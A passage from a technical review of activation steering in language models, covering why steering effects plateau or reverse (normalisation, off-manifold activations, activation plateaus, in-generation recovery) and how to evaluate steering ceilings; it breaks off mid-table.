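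Direct comparisons show that multiple-choice scores and free text can lead to different conclusions. Gao and colleagues found this when they applied published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to two Llama 2 chat models. Raj tested the same three behaviours on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that multiple-choice gains carried over unevenly to free text. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* describes an earlier evaluation by Pres and colleagues, which included free text and found weaker effects than previous work had reported for several behaviours.

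Free text isn't always harder to steer. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries written by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, at strengths from −5 to 5, and could control sentiment, topic and readability in all of them. On news articles, for instance, Llama 1B's average sentiment score rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at 2. A prompt asking for an optimistic summary brought it to 0.27.

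Toxicity, by contrast, barely changed in Llama 8B until the strength reached 2, and by then the text was deteriorating badly. An experimenter who stopped at 1 would have concluded that the vector had no effect. Topic scores for the same model rose up to a strength of 2 and were lower at 5, where the text had degraded. There were no tests between 2 and 5, so the peak could lie anywhere in that interval, and the highest measured score may be below the real maximum.

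### The best strength for each concept, or one for all

The reported maximum also depends on how an experimenter chooses α. These invented scores show three concepts that respond equally well to steering, but at different strengths:

| Concept | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Formality | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Humour | 10 | 40 | 75 |
| Mean | 43 | 53 | 45 |

When all three concepts share one strength, the best mean is 53. Picking the best strength for each concept gives 80, 70 and 75, a mean of 75. The mean of 53 estimates what a user would get from a fixed setting, while 75 estimates what is possible after tuning. AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, tunes the strength separately for each concept, so its scores should be compared with the mean of 75.

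The vector length that works best can also differ widely between models. In *Same recipe, different curves*, Llama 3.1 8B needed a vector about 3.6 times as long as Qwen2.5-7B did to reach its best usable formality score, even after adjusting for the size of each model's activations. The choice of layer matters too. In *Where to Steer* (2026), a method that picks a layer for each input outperformed steering at one fixed layer, on both free text and multiple choice. A ceiling measured at a fixed layer may therefore be lower than the model's actual limit.

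Tuning the steering strength can also inflate the maximum score by chance. Suppose an experimenter tests a vector that has no effect at eight strengths, and each score has a random error of about 3 points. The highest of the eight scores will on average be about 4 points above the true value. Choosing the strength on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another removes this bias.

Raj's study does this for seven behaviours, fixing the layer and strength on one set of questions and then measuring the effect on new ones. The ranking of the behavioural gains hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.945), although a rank correlation would not show whether all the gains had shrunk by the same proportion. The side effects were harder to predict. Raj chose strengths that were expected to lower scores on three tests of general ability by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. On new data,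 only 37.5 per cent of the settings chosen for the 1-point limit both kept their behavioural effect and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7 per cent for the 3-point limit and 76.8 per cent for the 5-point limit. Each test had at most 1,500 questions, so chance could account for some failures at the 1-point limit. Even so, a usable ceiling estimated on the tuning data alone may be too high.

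### When a judge scores broken text

The average trait score can fall while the trait is still getting stronger if the judge's scoring assumes meaningful text, as Bas and Novak's did. Suppose that at α = 2, 10 per cent of answers are incoherent and score 0, while the rest average 70, for an overall mean of 63. At α = 3, 60 per cent are incoherent and the rest average 90, for a mean of 36. The mean has fallen by 27 points, although the coherent answers score 20 points higher. The usable ceiling is real in this example, but a method that preserved coherence might raise it. Scoring only the coherent answers would introduce a different error, since they may come from the prompts that were easiest to steer.

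Broken text can also score too high. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that a judge can mistake nonsense for hallucination, which makes a failed intervention look successful, so the paper has its judge score answers on two axes. Automatic measures have the same weakness. In *Same recipe, different curves*, the largest formality effect came from repetitive text produced by steering Mistral-7B at an early layer. The effect was 15.6, three times the whole range of the scale as the post describes it. In the summarisation study, readability measures gave conflicting results for Llama 3B above a strength of 2, once the text had broken down.

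Human ratings help show which scores to trust. Gao and colleagues had three LLM judges score 918 free-text answers and used the median score for each. Two people then rated 180 of them without knowing which condition each answer came from, and a third settled disagreements.

### What a convincing test would report

To show that a ceiling belongs to the model or the steering method, a study would need to report:

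- The target score and where it comes from, such as a prompted or fine-tuned model on the same test. Readers also need to know the highest score the scale allows.
- Results at every strength, from the first visible effect to the point where the text breaks down, with closely spaced values around the peak. As in Raj's study, the length of the added vector relative to a typical activation makes strengths easier to compare. If the study picks a best strength, it should give the rule for choosing it and a score on new prompts.
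- Results for individual inputs at each strength, including the share that moved the wrong way.
- Coherence and relevance at each strength, scored on the same outputs as the behaviour, with human ratings for a sample that includes broken text.
- Several estimates of the vector from separate samples, their cosine similarities, and a dose-response curve for each. A random vector of the same length, which Raj uses as one of the controls, shows how much of the change any disturbance of that size would cause.

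## Why does the effect of steering level off or reverse?

If a ceiling remains after such checks, there are two possible explanations, which could both be true. The first is that the arithmetic that turns activations into word probabilities limits the effect, even if later layers process the steered activations well. The second is that strong steering pushes activations off the activation manifold, where later layers process them badly. If this second problem is the main one, steering along a path that stays closer to the manifold should raise the usable ceiling.

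### A model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove their results for a model much simpler than a transformer. Each context (the text so far) has a vector h, which training can set freely, and a single matrix W turns h into a score for every token. The model has no attention, no feed-forward blocks and no normalisation. Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is a difference of means. The proofs rest on four assumptions:

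- A concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts.
- All the tokens in a context belong to the same concept.
- A token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts.
- Training has succeeded perfectly, so the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data.

Real texts mix concepts, and an abstract concept such as honesty doesn't correspond to a list of words, as the paper acknowledges. In return for these simplifications, the effect of steering on a token z comes down to one number:

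M(z) = average of log p(z) over contexts with the concept − average of log p(z) over contexts without it

Because W is linear, adding αv to the context vector adds αM(z) to the token's score, plus a constant that is the same for every token and cancels out. If p₀(z) is the token's probability without steering, its probability with steering is proportional to

p₀(z) · exp(αM(z))

A token gains probability as long as its M is above the current probability-weighted average of M. Steering raises that average because it moves probability towards tokens with a high M. The probability of a typical token therefore rises until the average reaches that token's M, and then falls. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising, and those with the lowest M fall throughout. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it, so over some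 range of α the concept's tokens are still gaining probability while the others are losing it.

### The concept saturates while the wording narrows

For example, suppose a vector steers towards joy in a vocabulary of three tokens. The tokens "happy", "ecstatic" and "table" have unsteered probabilities of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75, and their values of M are 1, 2 and −1. Only the first two belong to the concept. The log-odds in the last column are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the concept's probability to the probability of all other tokens.

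| Strength α | "happy" | "ecstatic" | "table" | Joy as a whole | Log-odds of joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −1.1 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 6.5 |

The probability of "happy" peaks at α ≈ 1.13, where the average M reaches 1, and then falls as "ecstatic" replaces it. The total probability of words for the concept never falls, but it rises by only two percentage points between α = 2 and α = 3, while the share of "ecstatic" within that total grows from about 65 to 83 per cent. A judge who checks only for joy would therefore see a plateau and miss that the output keeps repeating the same word.

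The probability levels off because it cannot exceed 1. The log-odds have no such limit, and they climb by 2.3 to 2.8 with every step. The two are related by

probability of the concept = ½ · (1 + tanh(log-odds ÷ 2))

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that concept probabilities follow a curve of this form, and that the target concept always gains as α grows. The horizontal axis may be stretched in places, because the log-odds need not grow at a constant rate. This matches the sigmoid curves they measured in real models. Experimenters estimate the concept's probability from sampled text, which can make the start of the curve look flatter than it is: the probability of joyful words may already be rising while they are still too rare to turn up in a sample.

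The formula also shows why no single strength suits every prompt. Suppose a different prompt makes "ecstatic" a hundred times less likely before steering (0.0005) and "table" slightly more likely (0.7995). "Ecstatic" then overtakes "table" only at α ≈ 2.5, compared with α ≈ 0.9 in the original example. If the text breaks down at α = 2, the vector can make "ecstatic" the more likely word before that point only on the original prompt.

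*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a related limit in real language models. It tested difference-of-means vectors and random directions at steering strengths from 0.4 to 100, and used a judge to score the text's fluency. As long as the text stayed fluent, both kinds of vector promoted the same group of tokens, those that respond to the concept in that context. The paper concludes that when a concept isn't responsive in the current context, even a well-chosen vector won't produce it without making the text less fluent. Some of a vector's apparent effect may therefore come from the prompt.

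### What steering costs at low strengths

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' last theorem about the simplified model explains why the cross-entropy they measured rose with roughly the square of a small steering strength. Close to α = 0, the increase is approximately

½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of M over the tokens the model predicts, averaged over contexts. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach, so a small push in any direction can only make it worse. The cost starts out flat and then curves upwards. In the joy example V is 0.95, and the exact cost is 0.005 at α = 0.1 and 0.021 at α = 0.2.

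The paper concludes from this that steering necessarily degrades overall performance, but that need not hold for a particular task, because real models are not perfectly trained and cross-entropy on general text is only one measure of performance. When Xu and colleagues measured utility, their score for producing a valid answer, it sometimes rose slightly under weak steering. The theorem does explain why weak steering can seem to do almost no harm. Halving a small α removes three quarters of the increase in cross-entropy but, on the steep part of the concept curve, only about half the effect.

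The simplified model correctly predicts that a few tokens take over at high strengths. It also predicts that these are the tokens with the most extreme M, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that in real models this holds for steering at the final layer and not generally at intermediate layers, where experimenters usually steer. At high strengths, the loss levels off in real models, whereas in the simplified model it keeps growing without limit, eventually by about 2.45 for each unit of α in the joy example.

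### Normalisation erases the prompt

Layer normalisation limits the effect of steering. It rescales the input to each block, so the block can respond to the activation's direction but not to its length. Increasing α makes the steered activation longer, but can turn it no further than the direction of the steering vector.

The table below shows this with invented numbers. Two prompts produce activations of length 10 that are at right angles to each other and to a steering vector of length 1.

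| Strength α | Length after steering | Cosine with the steering vector | Cosine between the two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 22.4 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 41.2 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Increasing the steering strength α from 0 to 10 raises the cosine with the steering vector by 0.71, while increasing it from 20 to 40 raises the cosine by only 0.08. As α increases, the two prompts become nearly indistinguishable.

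Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this happens in a full transformer when the experimenter steers every token position. The model's final scores are

scores = W · LN(h + αv + R(α))

where LN is the normalisation and R(α) is everything the later layers add in response to steering, including any active correction of it. Because those layers read normalised inputs, R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes. The term αv eventually outweighs everything else, and the scores approach W · LN(v), which no longer contains the prompt. This is why the measured cross-entropy levels off.

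Each steering vector therefore has its own final level, which depends on the words it makes most likely once the prompt no longer has any influence. This would explain why the score for joy stays high, while the score for Louapre's Eiffel Tower latent, which ends up producing the letter E, falls back. So normalisation can account for both a plateau and a reversal without assuming that the later layers malfunction. However, the theorem describes extreme steering strengths, and it is little help in predicting the quality of the text at the moderate strengths an experimenter would want to use.

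### When activations leave the manifold

Xu and colleagues start from the activation manifold instead. For every question they have two prepared answers, one that shows the target concept and one that shows its opposite. "Preference log-odds" are the logarithm of the first answer's probability divided by the second's. Their utility score uses the total probability of the two answers. (It would also fall if the model switched to another answer that was just as sensible.)

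The experiments used Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on three datasets: questions about psychopathic traits, open-ended questions about seeking power, and ten concepts from AxBench. As the steering strength m grows, the preference log-odds first rise in a nearly straight line, then the curve bends and finally flattens out. Utility is highest close to m = 0, declines on both sides and then flattens as well. The limit on probabilities can't be the cause of the flattening in preference, because log-odds have no upper limit. In the joy example, they climb steadily even when the probability has almost reached 1.

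Xu and colleagues describe the preference curve with the formula

preference log-odds = (αₚm + βₚ) · D(m) + bₚ

Here αₚ measures how well the steering vector lines up with the direction the model uses for the preference. βₚ is how far the unsteered activation already extends along that direction, and bₚ is a constant offset. D(m) stands for how reliably the later layers can process the steered activation. It is 1 at full reliability and shrinks as the activation moves away from the manifold:

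D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² ÷ L)^(−p)

The activation is closest to the manifold at steering strength m₊. L is how far the activation can move from the manifold before reliability drops noticeably, and p determines how steeply reliability then falls. The three parameters take separate values for negative strengths.

In the straight-line range, D is close to 1, so each unit of m adds about αₚ to the log-odds. The curve bends when (m − m₊)² becomes comparable to L and the loss of reliability starts to offset the gain from stronger steering. In the flat range, the gain and loss roughly balance, or D has become so small that the log-odds settle near bₚ. The formula for utility leaves out the αₚm term, on the assumption that a preference vector doesn't point along the utility direction, so utility can change only through D.

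### How much a good fit proves

The formula fits the measured curves closely. Xu and colleagues measure the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a curve that does no better than a flat line at the average. Most of the values for preference are above 0.95, and the lowest is 0.83. For utility, all are at least 0.96.

The formula has up to nine adjustable numbers for each preference curve (αₚ, βₚ and bₚ, plus three for the decay on each side of zero), so it would fit many curves well. Changing p alone can produce very different shapes. The values below come from the formula with αₚ = 1, L = 9 and the other constants set to 0.

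| Strength m | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 2.12 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 4.01 | 2.68 | 1.20 |
| 12 | 5.91 | 2.91 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 9.46 | 2.99 | 0.30 |

With p = 0.25 the effect keeps growing, with p = 0.5 it levels off near 3, and with p = 1 it peaks and falls back almost to zero. The formula can fit a ceiling, a reversal or neither, so a high R² doesn't show that leaving the manifold caused the shape. Xu and colleagues also infer D from the same curves it is meant to explain, and they don't measure how far the steered activations are from the manifold.

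As a harder test, Xu and colleagues fitted the curves on training questions and applied them unchanged to test questions. For steering vectors, the R² for preference was mostly between 0.65 and 0.99, with one value of −0.14, which is worse than a flat line. For interventions that retrain a layer's weights, the worst values were −4.25 and −12.03, both on AxBench. With only eight test questions per AxBench concept, chance differences between the training and test questions may explain part of the failure. The curves for steering vectors seem to capture a pattern that carries over to new questions, but they don't necessarily explain it.

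Normalisation also predicts a flat range. If the final scores approach a fixed value at high strengths, so does the difference between the log-probabilities of any two answers. An experimenter could distinguish the accounts by measuring each steered activation's distance from the manifold directly and checking whether that distance predicts where the curve bends. The formulas also allow preference and utility to have different decay functions, but if the decay function D reflects the state of the activation, the same D should fit both curves.

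### Steering along a curve

A more direct test is to keep the activations on the manifold and see whether steering improves. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues did this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using concepts with a known order, such as the days of the week. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions like "What day is four days after Monday?" and, for each day, averaged the layer 28 activations over the questions with that answer. The seven averages form a loop, with neighbouring days next to each other.

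A straight line between two days cuts across the inside of the loop. If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would lie only 22 per cent of the way from the centre to the edge, at a similar distance from all seven days. Wurgaft and colleagues compared two ways of getting from one day to another:

1. Fit a smooth curve through the seven averages.
2. Choose 50 points along the curve between the two days, and 50 along the straight line.
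3. Replace the model's activation with each point in turn and record the probabilities of the answers.
4. Measure how far these probabilities are from the ones the model produces without intervention.

Along the curve, probability moved smoothly from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. The total deviation from natural outputs was 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for the line. Months, letters and ages gave similar ratios, and on average the curved paths were 2.8 times closer to natural behaviour.

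Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards from natural-looking sequences of output probabilities, searching for activations that would produce them. For weekdays, the manifold path accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in those activations, compared with 42 per cent for a straight line. This is good evidence that the shape of the activation space affects behaviour, and that a straight path can cause avoidable damage.

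This experiment doesn't show that curved paths raise the ceiling. The straight and curved paths begin and end at the same two averages, so they differ only in between. Strong steering usually goes past the average positive example, into a range the experiment didn't cover. The outputs were also single tokens, and Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal and sycophancy among the concepts still untested. Drawing the curve requires knowing the order of the days in advance, and a trait like honesty has no obvious equivalent order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a variant that learns the manifold from the data instead.

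Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, applied curved paths to behaviours of that kind. Their method uses kernel principal component analysis to map activations into a space where curved structure becomes straighter. It takes a straight step there and maps the result back, which gives a curved step in the original space. They compared it with ordinary steering on Llama 3.2 1B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The table shows the largest increase for each behaviour. The first four rows give percentage points of probability on multiple-choice questions, and the last four give points on a judge's 100-point scale for free text.

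| Behaviour | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
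| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curved steering did better than straight steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. In free text it did better in three, worse in four and equally well in one, and on Llama, straight steering moved rudeness more than three times as far. Raj and others have found that multiple-choice gains don't always carry over to free text. The scores for curved and straight steering also don't measure coherence. The results therefore don't show whether curved steering raises the usable ceiling.

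The multiple-choice gains may not come from the manifold either. For corrigibility in Llama, Raval and colleagues grouped the activations into clusters and found that each cluster needed a different steering direction. A single vector can only be a compromise between these directions, whereas the curved method changes both the direction and the size of the step with the input. Testing an ordinary method that picks a separate vector for each cluster would show how much of the gain comes from this flexibility.

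### Moving steered activations back

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, provide the most direct test of whether returning to the manifold raises the usable ceiling. They trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from ordinary web text. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to turn random noise into realistic examples. Luo and colleagues used theirs to repair activations after steering:

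1. Add the steering vector as usual.
2. Mix the steered activation half and half with random noise.
3. Have the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps, which draws the activation towards ones it has learned to regard as typical.
4. Pass the result to the rest of the language model.

The repair may also remove some of the steering, so comparing steering with and without it at the same strength α would be unfair. Luo and colleagues instead varied α and compared how strongly each method expressed the concept at a given level of fluency. At the same fluency, steering with the repair expressed the concept more strongly, both for 500 SAE directions in the base version of Llama 8B and for three personality traits in the instruction-tuned version. For the "evil" trait, the text was as fluent at a strength of 3.0 with the repair as at 2.0 without it. But that fluency score was only 34 out of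 100, so the text had already deteriorated in both cases.

Two further results support the manifold account. Diffusion models trained with more computation matched real activations better and gave better results when Llama 1B was steered towards positive sentiment. When Luo and colleagues put unsteered activations through the same repair, the language model's predictions became slightly worse, so the repair helps only when steering has done damage and does not improve fluency in general.

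*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) builds a correction into the language model. The model's layers keep only the strongest entries of a sparse code, so they can discard unusual components that steering introduces. In a test modelled on Luo and colleagues' work, the concept score peaked at about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for a conventional model, and fluency declined more slowly. The two models differ in architecture as well as in how they handle steering, so the comparison is weaker evidence that the correction caused the improvement. Both studies found a higher usable ceiling, but strong steering still reduced fluency in each.

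### Angle and length

Staying close to the manifold could mean keeping an activation's usual length, its usual direction or both. Adding a vector changes both at once, as the table with two prompts showed. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated the two changes in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment.

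Researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise each concept from a model's activations. Classifiers given only the activation's direction did almost as well as those given the whole activation, while classifiers given only its length did little better than guessing. This suggests that the direction carries most of the information about these concepts. Several recent methods rely on this idea and rotate the activation towards the steering vector while keeping the activation's length fixed.

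Aparin and Gaintseva then rotated each activation to a fixed angle from the steering vector, with a cosine of up to 0.7, and multiplied its length by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. The multiplier had little effect on the concept scores, but at a cosine of 0.7, lengthening the activations reduced perplexity (another measure of how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of up to 1.8. A multiplier of 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity in every test at that angle. It was the largest they tried, so the best value may be higher.

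Keeping the original length is therefore not always the safest choice. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity for information other than the concept, but lengthening an activation doesn't change the relative sizes of its components, and a block that normalises its input receives the same numbers as before. The benefit has to come from the residual stream, where the outputs that later layers add are smaller relative to a longer activation. If a strongly rotated activation causes those layers to produce harmful outputs, the outputs would then have less effect.

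*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) restores the original length after steering and reports a "consistent and sizeable benefit". The benefit may not come only from restoring the length, because the method also limits the projection and uses a repetition penalty. Louapre's fluency scores had already improved with a repetition penalty and less random sampling, without any rescaling. The effect of keeping the length fixed may also depend on the angle between the activation and the steering vector. Rotating an activation to a cosine of 0.1 without changing its length keeps 99 per cent of the component at right angles to the steering vector, but rotating it to 0.7 keeps only 71 per cent, so keeping the length fixed could do harm only when steering is strong.

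## Do models counteract steering as they run?

In the explanations so far, steering loses its effect as a by-product of normalisation, or because later layers process unusual activations badly. A model might also counteract steering. Within a single pass, later layers could add something to the residual stream that cancels part of the steering vector. Over a whole answer, a model pushed off topic by steering could return to the question. There is evidence for both, but counteraction produces a ceiling only if it keeps growing with the steering strength α.

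### Small changes barely affect the output

The first evidence came from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. In *Interim research report*, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) took the early-layer activation of the last token in a ten-token text and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. When Heimersheim started from a randomly drawn artificial activation instead, the probabilities began to change immediately.

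A rotation of 40 degrees is large. To turn an activation that far, a vector added at right angles to it must be about 84 per cent as long as the activation. Louapre's Eiffel Tower vector was about half as long as a typical activation at the strengths where Llama's answers changed, which corresponds to a rotation of about 27 degrees. The comparison is rough because the models differ and Heimersheim's directions were random.

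Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found a similar pattern between pairs of prompts in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a blend of the activations from two prompts, and gradually moved the blend from one to the other. With unrelated prompts, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, changed sharply over a short stretch of the blend, then stayed close to the second's. They call the areas where the output barely changes "stable regions". With near-identical prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a steady rate. Untrained models had no stable regions, and the boundaries between regions were sharper in larger models and after more training.

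Plateaus have a different cause from the ceiling that normalisation produces. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that each successive layer of GPT-2 Large flattens the plateaus and sharpens the jump between them. Freezing the outputs of the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus, whereas freezing the attention blocks made little difference. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost identical plateaus.

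This protection may be weaker for activations that a model would not produce itself. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by combining SAE latents. Even when these matched real activations in how rare the latents were and how their directions related to one another, the plateaus around them were less pronounced. Heavily steered activations might lose some protection in the same way, although the experiment did not test steering.

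### Do models protect some directions more than others?

One theory is that plateaus are a form of error correction. Language models seem to represent far more features (concepts tracked by directions in their activations) than the activations have dimensions. The directions therefore have to overlap, so each active feature also produces a faint false reading on many others. A model that responded only to readings above a threshold would filter out this noise. It would also filter out a random change, which spreads over thousands of features and affects each reading only slightly. A change along a single feature's direction could be much smaller and still pass the threshold.

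An early test of this prediction was inconclusive. Heimersheim found that rotating towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than rotating in a random direction, but lost confidence in the result after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim) introduced a better baseline for such comparisons.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) devised a stricter test in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asking whether a model responds more to a candidate feature direction than to a mixture of two such directions.

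1. Take the last token's activation at layer 2 for each of 30 short web texts.
2. Rotate it towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed (a "norm-matched" rotation).
3. At each angle, measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved from its normal position, and take the median over the 30 texts.
4. Record the plateau-breaking angle, which is the smallest angle at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half the largest movement that the less responsive direction can produce.
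5. Repeat this for mixtures of the two directions in different proportions.

For each pair they then fitted the exponent p in

(a/A)ᵖ + (b/B)ᵖ = 1

A and B are the distances at which each direction alone breaks the plateau. When a mixture breaks the plateau, a and b are how far it extends along each direction. If p is 2, mixtures work as well as the pure directions, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each. If p is above 2, a mixture must go further. Suppose each direction alone breaks the plateau at 30 degrees. An equal mixture also breaks it at 30 degrees if p is 2, but needs 31.5 degrees if p is 2.3 and 34 degrees if p is 3. As p grows without limit, the angle approaches 45 degrees.

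These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Type of direction | Mean p | 95% range for the mean | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| Directions optimised for a large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between random pairs of texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |
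| Directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |

The differences between random pairs are the most demanding control. Like a steering vector, each is an average of differences between real activations, but the pairs share no concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. For the difference-of-means directions, the mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when they changed the model, the layer, the threshold or the measure of change.

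The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture has to extend only about 5 per cent further than a pure direction. The true value of p could be higher, because the candidate directions may not match the model's features exactly. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge another explanation for plateaus, in which later layers return activations to the manifold without correcting individual features.

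If the error-correction account is right, error correction is unlikely to cause a ceiling for a good steering vector. It suppresses noise and lets features through, so it should weaken a noisy vector more than one that matches a feature.

### The added vector fades in later layers

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with and without an added steering vector. At each later layer, they subtracted one activation from the other and measured the projection of the difference onto the vector. The projection decayed roughly exponentially. Because the residual stream is a running sum, later layers must have written something pointing the opposite way. The cosine similarity between the two activations also returned towards 1, but this is weaker evidence of counteraction, because the residual stream normally gets longer from layer to layer,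 which makes a fixed difference relatively smaller.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports a related sign of correction in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary activations get longer as they pass through the layers, but artificial ones with similar statistics got shorter at many layers. An activation can get shorter only if the layer's output points partly against it. After passing through more layers, the artificial activations grew at close to the normal rate.

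A vector that fades may already have had its effect. Hahami and colleagues also added a vector to one of five sentences at layer 2, asked the model which sentence it was, and read off the answer the model would have given at each layer. That answer was right 28 per cent of the time at layer 4, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance, but 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20. Information about the vector had evidently moved into other parts of the activation. The decay therefore shows that later layers remove the vector itself, but not how much of the change in behaviour they prevent.

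### Steering from one region to another

If activations sit in separate stable regions, steering should work by moving them from one region to the next. It should fail if the vector is too weak to cross the boundary or so strong that it overshoots. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. To find the regions, which they call basins, they rotated each activation in the steering direction and looked for angles at which the output of the next few layers barely changed. Their adaptive method then set a separate strength for each token, so that the activation landed in the middle of the next basin.

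The table compares this method with fixed strengths and with the best strength for each token, found by trying many strengths and checking the results. It gives the percentage of predicted tokens that were in Chinese or in another script. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, belong to no particular language. Each test used 10,000 tokens.

| Choice of strength | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: other | Web text: Chinese | Web text: other |
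|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at α = 1 | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Fixed, after tuning on Wikipedia | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Adaptive | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best for each token | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

The adaptive method did better than a tuned fixed strength on both kinds of text, as the theory predicts, but most of the improvement over α = 1 came from ordinary tuning. The adaptive method closed 9 per cent of the remaining gap in Chinese tokens between the tuned strength and the best possible one on Wikipedia, and 41 per cent on web text. About 4 per cent of tokens stayed in another script even at the best strength, mainly where the model was in the middle of a word, so a poor choice of α does not explain them. The test covers only single next tokens, so it doesn't show whether longer text would stay coherent.

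In another experiment, Finlayson and colleagues steered only the first token of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answer to "Why is the sky blue?", pushing it into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and the later tokens also fell in the refusal basin without being steered. In this example, the later text prolonged the effect of steering instead of undoing it.

### Restarting in the middle of an answer

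The text a model generates sometimes counteracts steering. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet or calculate probability. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. As each model answered, they added the direction of an unrelated SAE latent to its activations at every token. They set the strength separately for each latent, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt.

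In one example, Llama 3.3 70B answered a question about probability while being steered with a latent for body positions. It started to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and began again. The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

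The judge counted a new attempt only if the model explicitly started over, and an answer counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first. Llama 3.3 70B recovered in 3.8 per cent of answers, and each of the other models in less than 1 per cent. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. Because only one model exceeded 1 per cent, the experiment can't show whether size, architecture or training explains the difference.

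McKenzie and colleagues then varied the conditions for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Condition | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with SAE latents | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering with vectors from Wikipedia articles | 5.4% | 3.6% |
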